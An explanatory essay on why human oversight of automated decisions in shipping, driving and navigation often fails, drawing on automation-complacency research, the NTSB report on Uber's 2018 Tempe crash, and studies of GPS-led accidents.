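# Human-in-the-loop design for automated decisions with physical consequences, and why it fails in practice

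## What is a human in the loop supposed to do?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated decision before it takes effect. Engineers, regulators and companies also use the phrase loosely for anyone who supervises an automated system. Shipping lines, vehicle operators and warehouses rely on such people where software steers, picks routes, or plans orders and loads. They do so mainly to keep the software's mistakes from causing collisions, groundings or toppled cargo.

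Two invented cases illustrate the role. In the first, a coastal cargo ship is following a planned route on autopilot at 12 knots. Someone entered the wrong draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) while planning the voyage, so the software treated a shoal as safe water and drew the route across it. The officer on watch is supposed to notice this and steer away. In the second, a program at a container terminal decides where each container will go on the next ship. A customer has declared a 24-tonne container as 8 tonnes, so the program puts it near the top of a stack. A planner has to approve the plan before the cranes start.

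If the planner does nothing, the container stays on the quay. If the officer does nothing, the ship runs aground.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build a classification on that difference. The planner is a "gate", because no plan takes effect without him. The officer is a "switch", because the ship carries on by default and she can redirect it. She is a human on the loop, who watches a system that acts by itself and may intervene. The two roles can look alike. Baum and Laux point to a widely used scale of automation on which, at one level, the computer acts if the person approves and, at the next, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. These levels are only a small step apart on the scale, but if the supervisor has left the room, the first delays a departure and the second can let a wrong one go ahead.

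People can also review decisions afterwards. A terminal manager who compares last week's plans with the weights the cranes measured cannot rescue a container that is already at sea, but she can change how the program treats declarations from the customer who shipped it. This kind of review differs from earlier checks because the reviewer can no longer stop the decision. A planner who checks a whole night's plans in one batch before releasing any of them can still prevent harm, however long the check takes.

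One person often does several of these jobs. In Baum and Laux's example of an automated car, the driver must confirm each lane change and can override a route the car would otherwise follow.

Requiring human approval is not necessarily the strongest arrangement. As Baum and Laux note, somebody who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing, and a well-prepared watcher may give better protection. This is hard to see because people use "human in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the loose usage to separate traditions: in aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises grave actions, and in machine learning the human supplies labels and corrections for training. A vendor can satisfy one meaning and let the customer assume another. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues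 (2026) modelled their title on "greenwashing" to describe talk of a human in the loop that implies more safety than the arrangement provides.

### What the person is there for

*Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons a regulator might want a person in an automated process. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing the process down, have nothing to do with better decisions. On a ship or in a terminal, the usual hope is that the person will catch plain errors and take over when the system breaks down or meets a case outside its design. The person may also know things the software does not, such as that a particular customer always understates weights. Somebody also has to bear responsibility for the outcome.

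These purposes call for different powers. Crootof and colleagues observe that a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who only has to justify a decision needs to understand it but doesn't need the power to change it. A person who is there to absorb the blame may only need to be present. Suppose the terminal planner's screen shows only the declared weights. He can reject any plan he likes but has no grounds for rejecting this one, and his name will be on the approval. This arrangement makes someone responsible for the error but does nothing to correct it. The manager's weekly review, by contrast, makes good use of local knowledge but is no help in an emergency.

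Even a reviewer with real power may remove only some of the errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan computer system that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. Many errors remained after review, though the gap between the two rates is a poor measure of how much the reviewers helped, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

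*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and ranks three ways of doing so by difficulty. The easiest is a handover, in which the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Detecting errors is harder, because the system may appear to work normally while it is wrong. Intervening only on the bad outputs, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone, is the hardest.

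### What physical consequences change

At sea and on the road, speed and distance determine how long a person has to decide, whereas a bank reviewing a loan application can set its own deadline. At 12 knots, the cargo ship covers a fifth of a nautical mile each minute. If the officer recognises the shoal when it is half a mile ahead, and the ship needs three tenths of a mile to turn clear, she has one minute to decide and put the helm over. A truck at 90 km/h covers 25 metres a second, so it reaches an obstacle 100 metres ahead in four seconds, and the driver has even less time to decide because the truck needs some of that distance to brake. Some decisions leave no time at all. Baum and Laux observe that nobody can usefully supervise a car's emergency braking as it happens; a person can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

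Much of the damage is also permanent. An agency can refund a wrong fine, but no review can undo a drowning or an oil spill, so reviewing decisions afterwards protects only later ships. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to each action's risk and reversibility. It is about AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions too long for people to approve every step, but the principle suits cranes and ships equally well.

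The human's role also depends on whether the system can simply stop. The crane can, so waiting for the planner's approval delays the terminal by only a few minutes, but a ship that stops its engine near a shoal may drift onto it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on control rooms and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) likewise distinguished processes that can shut down cheaply from those, such as an aircraft in the air, that a person or an automatic system must first stabilise. She saw no role for a human rescuer in failures that unfold within seconds. In her view, the automatic response to such failures must be reliable, and if it can't be and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

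The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addresses this problem for autonomous cargo ships in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). Under the code, a ship that leaves its operating limits should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined in advance and that crews can test. The fallback state must not endanger people, other ships or the environment. A ship may need several independent fallback states, since an anchor that holds it in a shallow bay is useless in a deep strait.

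### The intervention chain

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice the error, understand it, decide what to do, act in time, and have the action take effect. These steps form an intervention chain, and if any of them fails, the error gets through. Gaube and colleagues similarly write that intervening takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it. IMO wants crews and remote operators to be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions and override it, with "ample time" and enough information to do so. Its code, which is voluntary for now, took effect on 1 July 2026 and keeps the master responsible for the ship even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

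A list of abilities doesn't show how often people will use them successfully. As an invented example, suppose supervisors notice 60% of the system's wrong decisions, understand the problem and decide correctly in 80% of the cases they notice, and act in time in 70% of those. Suppose also that the override then works 95% of the time.

| Step | Invented success rate | Left of 1,000 wrong decisions |
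|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.60 | 600 |
| Understand and decide correctly | 0.80 | 480 |
| Act in time | 0.70 | 336 |
| Override works | 0.95 | 319 |

The product of the four rates is about 0.32, so the reviewer misses about two thirds of the errors, even though none of the rates looks especially bad. If the system makes one wrong decision in 1,000, about one decision in 1,470 is wrong and uncaught. With a reviewer who caught 95% of the errors, that would fall to one in 20,000, so a safety case that assumes such a reviewer would understate the risk almost fourteenfold. For the reviewer to catch 95%, the four rates would have to average nearly 99%.

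On these figures, helping supervisors notice more errors would do more good than improving the override. If they noticed 90% of errors, the catch rate would rise from 32% to 48%, whereas a perfect override would raise it only to 34%.

Each rate is conditional on the step before it. The 70% describes only officers who have already noticed the shoal and chosen the right manoeuvre. A simulator exercise in which the instructor announces the fault therefore measures only the later steps. An analyst also can't safely multiply rates taken from different studies, because the steps affect one another. For example, an officer who notices the shoal late has less time to act.

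*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Crootof and colleagues recount, the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff noticed trouble, decided and acted, and their actions uncovered the core. The arithmetic above leaves out the harm that a person's intervention can cause. If the supervisor in the example also overturned one in 1,000 of the correct decisions, he would add about three times as many errors as he removed.

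The reviewer's 95% catch rate is also an assumption, and it may be too high because the machine may err in the same cases that people find hard. Heavy rain, for example, can clutter a radar picture and blur the view from the bridge window at the same time. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of errors in ordinary conditions and 50% in difficult ones, and that four fifths of the machine's errors come in difficult conditions. The reviewer then catches 59% of the machine's errors, and about one decision in 2,400 is wrong and uncaught.

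How much a human and a machine gain from checking the same hazards depends on how far their errors overlap. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes a hopeful case, in which a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 6% of hazards. If the assistant also missed everything the researcher missed, both would miss 20%, and the assistant would have added nothing. Experience with backup software suggests that the real overlap is somewhere in between. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), pairing two differently written programs cut failures by one or two orders of magnitude on average in experiments, a large gain but usually well below what would be expected if their failures were independent.

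People share blind spots as well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working separately made correlated mistakes. A later explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The paper expects a person and a machine to share fewer blind spots than two people or two machines, but it treats this as something to measure for each pairing, because a badly organised review easily destroys their independence.

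There is little direct evidence about shared failures. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), two diagnostic models both failed unusually often on 155 skin images that two dermatologists had both misjudged. The models also both succeeded unusually often on those images, which nobody has neatly explained. The result is a reason to test for shared failures, but two doctors and so few images are not enough to estimate how common they are.

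### Why the person is badly placed to do it

Four terms describe the most common ways supervisors go wrong. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. Experimenters have since measured this tendency in the laboratory. Automation bias is giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when the officer hears no depth alarm and does not look at the chart. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or recommendation, as when the planner approves the top-heavy stack.

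Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the design of the job produces such lapses, not the carelessness of individuals. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies going back to 1950, which had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a ship's steering gear were deteriorating, for example, an autopilot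 could hold course by using more and more rudder, and the officer would see a steady heading until the rudder reached its limit.

A company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, then asks the operator to confirm that the computer is deciding correctly. Bainbridge thought that a person could at best judge whether the results seemed acceptable.

Taking over is no easier. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner. Operators also need time to get a sense of what the process is doing. In manual plants, they used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to do this, but an emergency doesn't allow that much time. They also take over when something is already wrong and the task demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of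 automated plants were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors would never have the chance to develop.

In her paper she argues from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and some of her points apply to transport better than others. The half-hour limit is for watching a screen on which almost nothing changes. An officer alone on the bridge at night in open water is much closer to that case than one in a crowded strait, who has plenty to look at. The point about practice applies with fewer reservations, because it depends only on how rarely the person has to act.

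*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes the popular recommendation to relax approval requirements as a system proves reliable. This is sensible as far as the machine is concerned, but it can shift the supervisor from making regular decisions to watching for rare failures, with less practice each year at handling them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

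## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Bainbridge argued that people would monitor reliable machines badly. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the problem in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a computer flight simulation. They steered by hand to keep a marker on target and managed the aircraft's fuel, while an automatic routine detected system malfunctions. They were also supposed to monitor the routine and catch the malfunctions it missed.

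For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one. Later writers usually quote the detection rates as 33% with the constant routine and 82% with the variable one.

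When monitoring the automated routine was their only task, participants caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. They could see the malfunctions and knew how to respond. They missed failures when they also had to manage steering and fuel and the automated task seemed to need no supervision.

High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the steady condition included people whose automation was consistently poor. People plausibly settle into a routine when the machine's behaviour stops changing. Monitoring was much easier in the experiment than in most real work, because malfunctions occurred repeatedly within half an hour, whereas a ship's officer may go months without seeing the autopilot fail.

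### What an aid adds and what it takes away

The 1993 experiment compared two kinds of automation, so it could not show how people would have done with none. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

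The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters warned participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of omission errors and commission errors per person.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
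| Omission errors on 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Commission errors on 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People without the aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, while people with it missed about 41% of them. The comparison is a good one because both groups had the same events, gauges and steering task. People with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one participant followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

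The aid still improved the overall score. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants did better, but this was true only of the events the aid got wrong. Taking the averages at face value, participants with the aid got 11 more ordinary events right and about six fewer of the twelve events the aid got wrong. The aid would therefore have done net harm if a mistake on one of those twelve were more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake. If the aid failed a tenth as often and people checked it no less than before, that threshold would rise to about 20 times. Navigation errors can exceed even that, since running aground is far more than 20 times as bad as reporting a waypoint late.

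On average, the participants underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore fail to check an aid even when they know it makes mistakes. Those who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.66.

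Skitka's next experiment tested whether adding a second person would reduce both kinds of error. In it, 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair told to monitor the system. The pairs made as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. However, the experimenters also gave each co-pilot multiplication problems to stand in for other cockpit duties, so the second person was often busy. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much a colleague would help if monitoring were their only task.

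### Attention and the long watch

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks, because manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Steering goes visibly wrong within seconds if neglected, but a neglected automated task usually goes right anyway, so the person gets no signal of the neglect and looks at the task less the next time.

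Their account also covers people who look at information without taking it in. An officer may glance at a depth reading that contradicts the planned route but fail to register it because she is thinking about another ship. A record of where people looked therefore overstates how much they checked.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Training did reduce one kind of error in Skitka's second experiment. Telling people they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, but teaching them about commission and omission errors cut the average number of commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59. Even after this training, people followed 43% of the wrong instructions and made as many omission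 errors as before.

People get worse at monitoring over time even when no other task competes for their attention. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, after British radar operators in the Second World War had missed faint signals on long watches. In a study he published in 1948, people watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

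People may stop checking because continuous watching uses up their attention, even though they seem to be doing nothing. Drivers who watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated trip in a partly automated car detected fewer as the trip went on, and they reported high workload and stress. Boredom is another possible explanation, but people who monitor automation often describe the work as tiring. If watching does use up attention, a break would help more than a more interesting display.

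Rarity has an effect of its own, even on someone who is fresh. Suppose a watcher judges each radar echo by how threatening it looks, and real hazards usually, but not always, look worse than harmless echoes. If half of all echoes were hazards, she might set her threshold so that she missed 7% of the hazards and raised a false alarm on 7% of the harmless echoes. Now suppose that only one echo in 100 is a hazard. With the same threshold, she would raise about 66 false alarms for every nine hazards she caught. To make the fewest mistakes overall she should demand much stronger evidence, and she would then miss about half the hazards. (These figures assume bell-shaped distributions three standard deviations apart.)

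Real observers move in the same direction. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In the radar example, the stricter threshold makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times worse, the original threshold is about right, and the watcher should tolerate the false alarms it produces, which few people do for long.

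### Experiments with newer AI aids

Modern AI systems produce finished work that looks convincing, so reviewers may see even less that prompts them to look closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits software by itself. Each participant handled six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong in two where it failed an automatic check, and wrong in two where it passed. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

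Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. The rarity effect can't account for this, because the agent got four of the six tasks wrong. The automatic check was probably a major cause, since the code had passed it and many participants took that as enough. Those who found the defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed them. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less.

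A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the result holds up, it suggests that a crew's extra caution after a near miss may fade very quickly. That would fit the 1993 experiment, in which changing reliability kept people alert by regularly reminding them that the machine could fail.

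Reviewing code is somewhat like approving a stowage plan for a container ship. In both jobs, the reviewer sits at a desk, checks a finished product that has passed the software's own tests, and can ask for more evidence before letting the work go ahead. Reviewing code is much less like a bridge watch, because the programmers had no other task to do at the same time and the danger from a mistake did not grow while they thought.

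*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which fits the older finding that experts are susceptible if susceptibility is treated as a matter of degree.

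The 7% isn't comparable with Skitka's 65%, because Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert had already reached a correct answer alone, while Skitka's students had formed no earlier judgement to abandon. Judging a tissue image under time pressure is perhaps closest to interpreting a cluttered radar picture or a cargo scan, but the pathologists looked at still images and did not have to keep watch for a problem or control anything that moved.

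### When it makes sense not to check

Skipping a check can be reasonable, although we have so far treated a missed fault as the person's failure. Time spent on one check is not available for another. Suppose a dispatcher reviews routes for a delivery firm. Each check costs 40p of her time, and each missed faulty route costs £5,000. If one route in 10,000 is faulty, the expected loss from leaving a route unchecked is 50p, so checking is worthwhile. If one in 100,000 is faulty, the expected loss is only 5p, so each check wastes 35p. The break-even point is one fault in 12,500 routes.

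This assumes that a check always finds the fault. Suppose instead that her checks prevent only 32% of the losses, the catch rate in the earlier invented intervention chain. At one fault in 10,000, each check then saves an average of 16p and costs 40p. Checking would cover its cost only if at least one route in 4,000 were faulty. A reviewer with poor information or little time therefore has less reason to check at all, and she may check more without being told to if the firm gives her better tools.

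The stakes matter just as much. If a fault could cause £2 million of harm, a fully effective 40p check would cover its cost even at one fault in five million. But the person who does the check may not be the one who suffers the loss. The dispatcher gives up time and perhaps misses her hourly target, which the firm itself may have set. If a fault gets through, the firm loses the £5,000 or a stranger is hurt. So it can be sensible for her to skip a check that the firm or the stranger would want her to make.

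Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. Participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had done well so far. Some described this as a deliberate choice, while others noticed that they had stopped paying attention only after something went wrong.

The calculation also depends on a fault rate that an individual can rarely learn from experience. As a rule of thumb, after a run of faultless trials one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below three divided by the number of trials. After 1,000 faultless routes, the dispatcher can rule out rates above about one in 333. To be equally sure that the rate was below her break-even point of one in 12,500, she would need some 37,500 faultless routes, and a software update could make the earlier ones irrelevant. She also won't learn of a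 fault on a route she did not check unless it comes to light some other way, so the system's record seems to improve once she stops checking.

A rational wish to save effort therefore explains some neglect but not all of it. Skitka's participants believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they could have checked by glancing at a gauge. But the joystick needed constant attention, and the students had little to lose. When mistakes have almost no consequences for participants, an experiment can't easily distinguish bias from a belief that the task isn't worth the effort.

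### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two researchers on human supervision of machines, argued in 2000 that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency. Even a perfect person with several instruments to watch can look at each one only from time to time, and some faults will come and go between looks. In Skitka's experiments, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red, so someone who sensibly looked at it every 20 seconds would miss half of these events. To show complacency, an investigator first has to establish how often the person should have looked, and then show that they looked less often.

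Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error and accidents, argued more broadly in 2004 that people often use words such as "complacency" to rename an outcome and then present the new name as its cause. An investigator might say that the officer missed the shoal because she was complacent, when the only evidence of her complacency is that she missed it. No evidence could disprove such an explanation, and it leads investigators to examine the officer's character instead of her workload, her display and the length of her watch.

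The objection applies to many accident reports but less to the better experiments. If researchers decide in advance how often people should check the readings, and record which ones they open or where they look, the results can show whether people checked enough, regardless of whether an accident occurred. Skitka's unaided group provides another standard, since people with the same joystick and gauges noticed 97% of the events that the aided group often missed. The 1993 experiment is more open to the objection because complacency was inferred from missed automation failures, though its single-task condition showed that people could detect those failures.

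The critics leave open how often a person should check a reliable aid. Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor would look less often at an aid that was right 94% of the time, so some of the difference between Skitka's groups may reflect good judgment. How much depends on the harm a miss would cause. The experimenter decides that in the laboratory, but on a public road a miss can kill someone.

### The test vehicle in Tempe

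On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. One operator sat behind the wheel as the human on the loop. Uber instructed operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

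*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
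| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle"; predicted path still clear of the car | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane; software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle directly in the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins, with no alert | Still looking down |
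| About 1 | Hold continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the system | Turns the wheel |

The operator looked down for about five seconds, while the car travelled about 100 metres. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had detected the woman in good time but could not predict her path. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so she often appeared to be standing still. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false detections would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the hold, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid a collision. Otherwise, it would just sound an alert and begin to slow, even though harder braking might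 have made the impact less severe.

Volvo's emergency braking was off because both companies believed it would interfere with Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had therefore left the operator as the main protection in this kind of emergency, and its software did not warn the operator that the emergency had begun.

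The operator was too distracted to provide that protection. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact.

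NTSB called this prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the kind of label Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. In this case, though, the evidence for it goes beyond the crash itself. Uber required the operator to monitor continuously, and the camera footage shows that she fell far short of this, including on stretches where nothing happened. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same road, 23 minutes before the crash.

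That earlier look also suggests that her vigilance did not simply fade during the trip. It came only about 15 minutes after the car had entered public roads, and she had put the phone in the console before setting off. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. She seems to have started the trip expecting that she would not have to intervene. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which must have felt like plenty of experience. But by the rule of thumb above, even 73 uneventful trips would rule out only dangerous failure rates above about one trip in 25.

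Watching an empty road was also tedious for the operator, while the risk of a miss fell on the pedestrian. Prosecutors later charged the operator, but the NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, looked for causes in the company as well. Its statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road. It then lists contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

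Uber had earlier put two operators in each car. It later installed the tablet, which simplified the monitoring task, and removed the second operator. NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and took away a layer of protection. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, which casts some doubt on how much a second monitor adds. But a second operator could also have seen the phone, which does not require spotting a rare hazard in the dark.

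Uber could have seen it too, since the inward-facing camera recorded every trip, but the NTSB found that managers rarely reviewed operators' behavior even though they had the means to. This operator had no reprimands and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

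## Why do people follow navigation instructions they could see are wrong?

The operator in Tempe missed a danger that the software gave no warning of. Navigation systems also lead people into commission errors, as when a driver turns onto a railway line because a voice said to turn right. Skitka's students could check their aid against a gauge, but drivers seldom have anything as clear to check against, and a navigation system gives them little help in telling a well-founded instruction from a poor one.

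### How a route becomes an instruction

A navigation program stores roads as short segments that meet at junctions, with attributes such as length, speed limit, surface and bridge clearance. When the driver enters an address, the program converts it to coordinates. It then scores each segment, usually by expected driving time plus penalties for tolls or awkward turns, and searches for the route with the lowest total. A vehicle profile, which might record a lorry's height and weight, rules out segments the vehicle can't use.

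During the trip, a receiver calculates the vehicle's position from satellite signals. This position is often several metres off, so the program moves it to the nearest road that fits, a step called map matching. When the matched position approaches a junction on the route, the driver hears an instruction such as "turn left".

Any of these parts can be wrong without setting off a warning. Suppose a lorry 4.2 metres high is heading to a warehouse. The fastest route takes six minutes but passes under a 3.9-metre bridge, and another route takes ten. If the map includes the clearance and the profile includes the lorry's height, the program picks the ten-minute route. If either figure is missing and the program treats a blank as "no restriction", it picks the six-minute route and tells the driver where to turn just as clearly.

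The route search tends to choose roads whose restrictions are missing from the map, because they look quicker than they are. Suppose one road in 100 has a missing restriction, and this makes it three times as likely to be on a route. Almost three in every 100 roads on the program's routes would then be unsuitable.

The instruction also leaves out information a driver would need to judge it, such as how much slower the next-best route was, or whether the data on the road's surface came from a recent survey or a default setting. A passenger reading a paper map would hesitate over a doubtful turning, and the driver would hear the hesitation, but the recorded voice has the same tone for every turn.

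### "Death by GPS"

The worst results are nicknamed "death by GPS". Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) studied them systematically in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*. Police departments and US safety agencies had no database of such incidents, so the researchers built one from the news. They searched a newspaper archive for English-language reports published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicates, they had 158 separate incidents.

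Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by type, seriousness and cause. They tested their consistency on 40 articles that both had coded. Agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Ninety of the incidents were crashes, 51 involving only one vehicle. In another 31 incidents people got stranded or stuck, and in 25 they made long detours. Seven drivers travelled a long way on the wrong side of the road, and five incidents involved trespassing. Altogether, 52 people died. In 120 cases, the reports had enough detail to assign a technical cause.

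| Faulty part | Typical result | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Road attributes missing or wrong | A lorry's route runs under a bridge too low for it | 64 |
| Spoken or displayed instruction | "First left" at a roundabout leads up a motorway exit ramp | 18 |
| Route preference | The "shortest" route follows a barely maintained road | 18 |
| Destination | Skiers bound for La Plagne arrive in Plagne, 715 km away | 15 |
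| Roads or other features missing or wrong | The map doesn't match the ground | 5 |

The maps nearly always contained the road but lacked the information that it was narrow, unpaved or had low clearance. Missing or wrong bridge clearances accounted for 17 incidents, and trucks were especially prone to errors in these road details. A truck driver using a car navigation app has this problem on every trip, because the app doesn't account for the vehicle's height.

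Percentages based on news reports are unreliable because editors prefer fatal or absurd incidents. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may exaggerate the share of fatal incidents, though it also misses crashes in which nobody survived to mention the device. About 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. Reporters tend to mention a navigation device only when the route is part of the story, which may be why single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes in the sample but only 15% in US data drawn from police reports.

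The nickname is also misleading because distraction played a part in 21 of the roughly 45 fatal incidents. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. These drivers were looking at the device instead of the road, which is dangerous even when the route is correct, so the 52 deaths are not a count of people who trusted a wrong instruction.

The study also can't show how often drivers follow visibly wrong instructions, because drivers who notice and ignore them don't make the news. Suppose 100 drivers a year have accidents after following such instructions. That would be one in ten if devices issued 1,000 of them a year, but one in 10,000 if they issued a million, and the news reports would be the same in both cases. In Skitka's experiment, the researchers planted the wrong instructions, so they knew how many there were and could report that students followed 65% of them. The study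 of news reports also leaves out successful trips, so it can't show whether navigation devices cause more accidents than they prevent. Lin and colleagues note that the devices have probably saved many lives.

### What drivers know and what they can see

A driver who follows a device into a swamp may have trusted it too much, not known the area, seen nothing that contradicted the route, or found it hard to turn back. These explanations often overlap, but they are worth separating because a driver who distrusted her device could still follow it for any of the last three reasons.

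Many of the reports involve unfamiliar surroundings. Among incidents where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the people involved were local, 78% involved people from outside the area. They included the driver in the swamp, who said, "I don't know the area at all." A local might have known that the road ended in water. However, the reports lacked this information for 37% of incidents, and people use navigation devices more when they are away from home. If half of all device-guided driving took place away from home, visitors would be about three and a half times as likely as locals to have such an incident, but if 78% of it did, their risk would be no higher.

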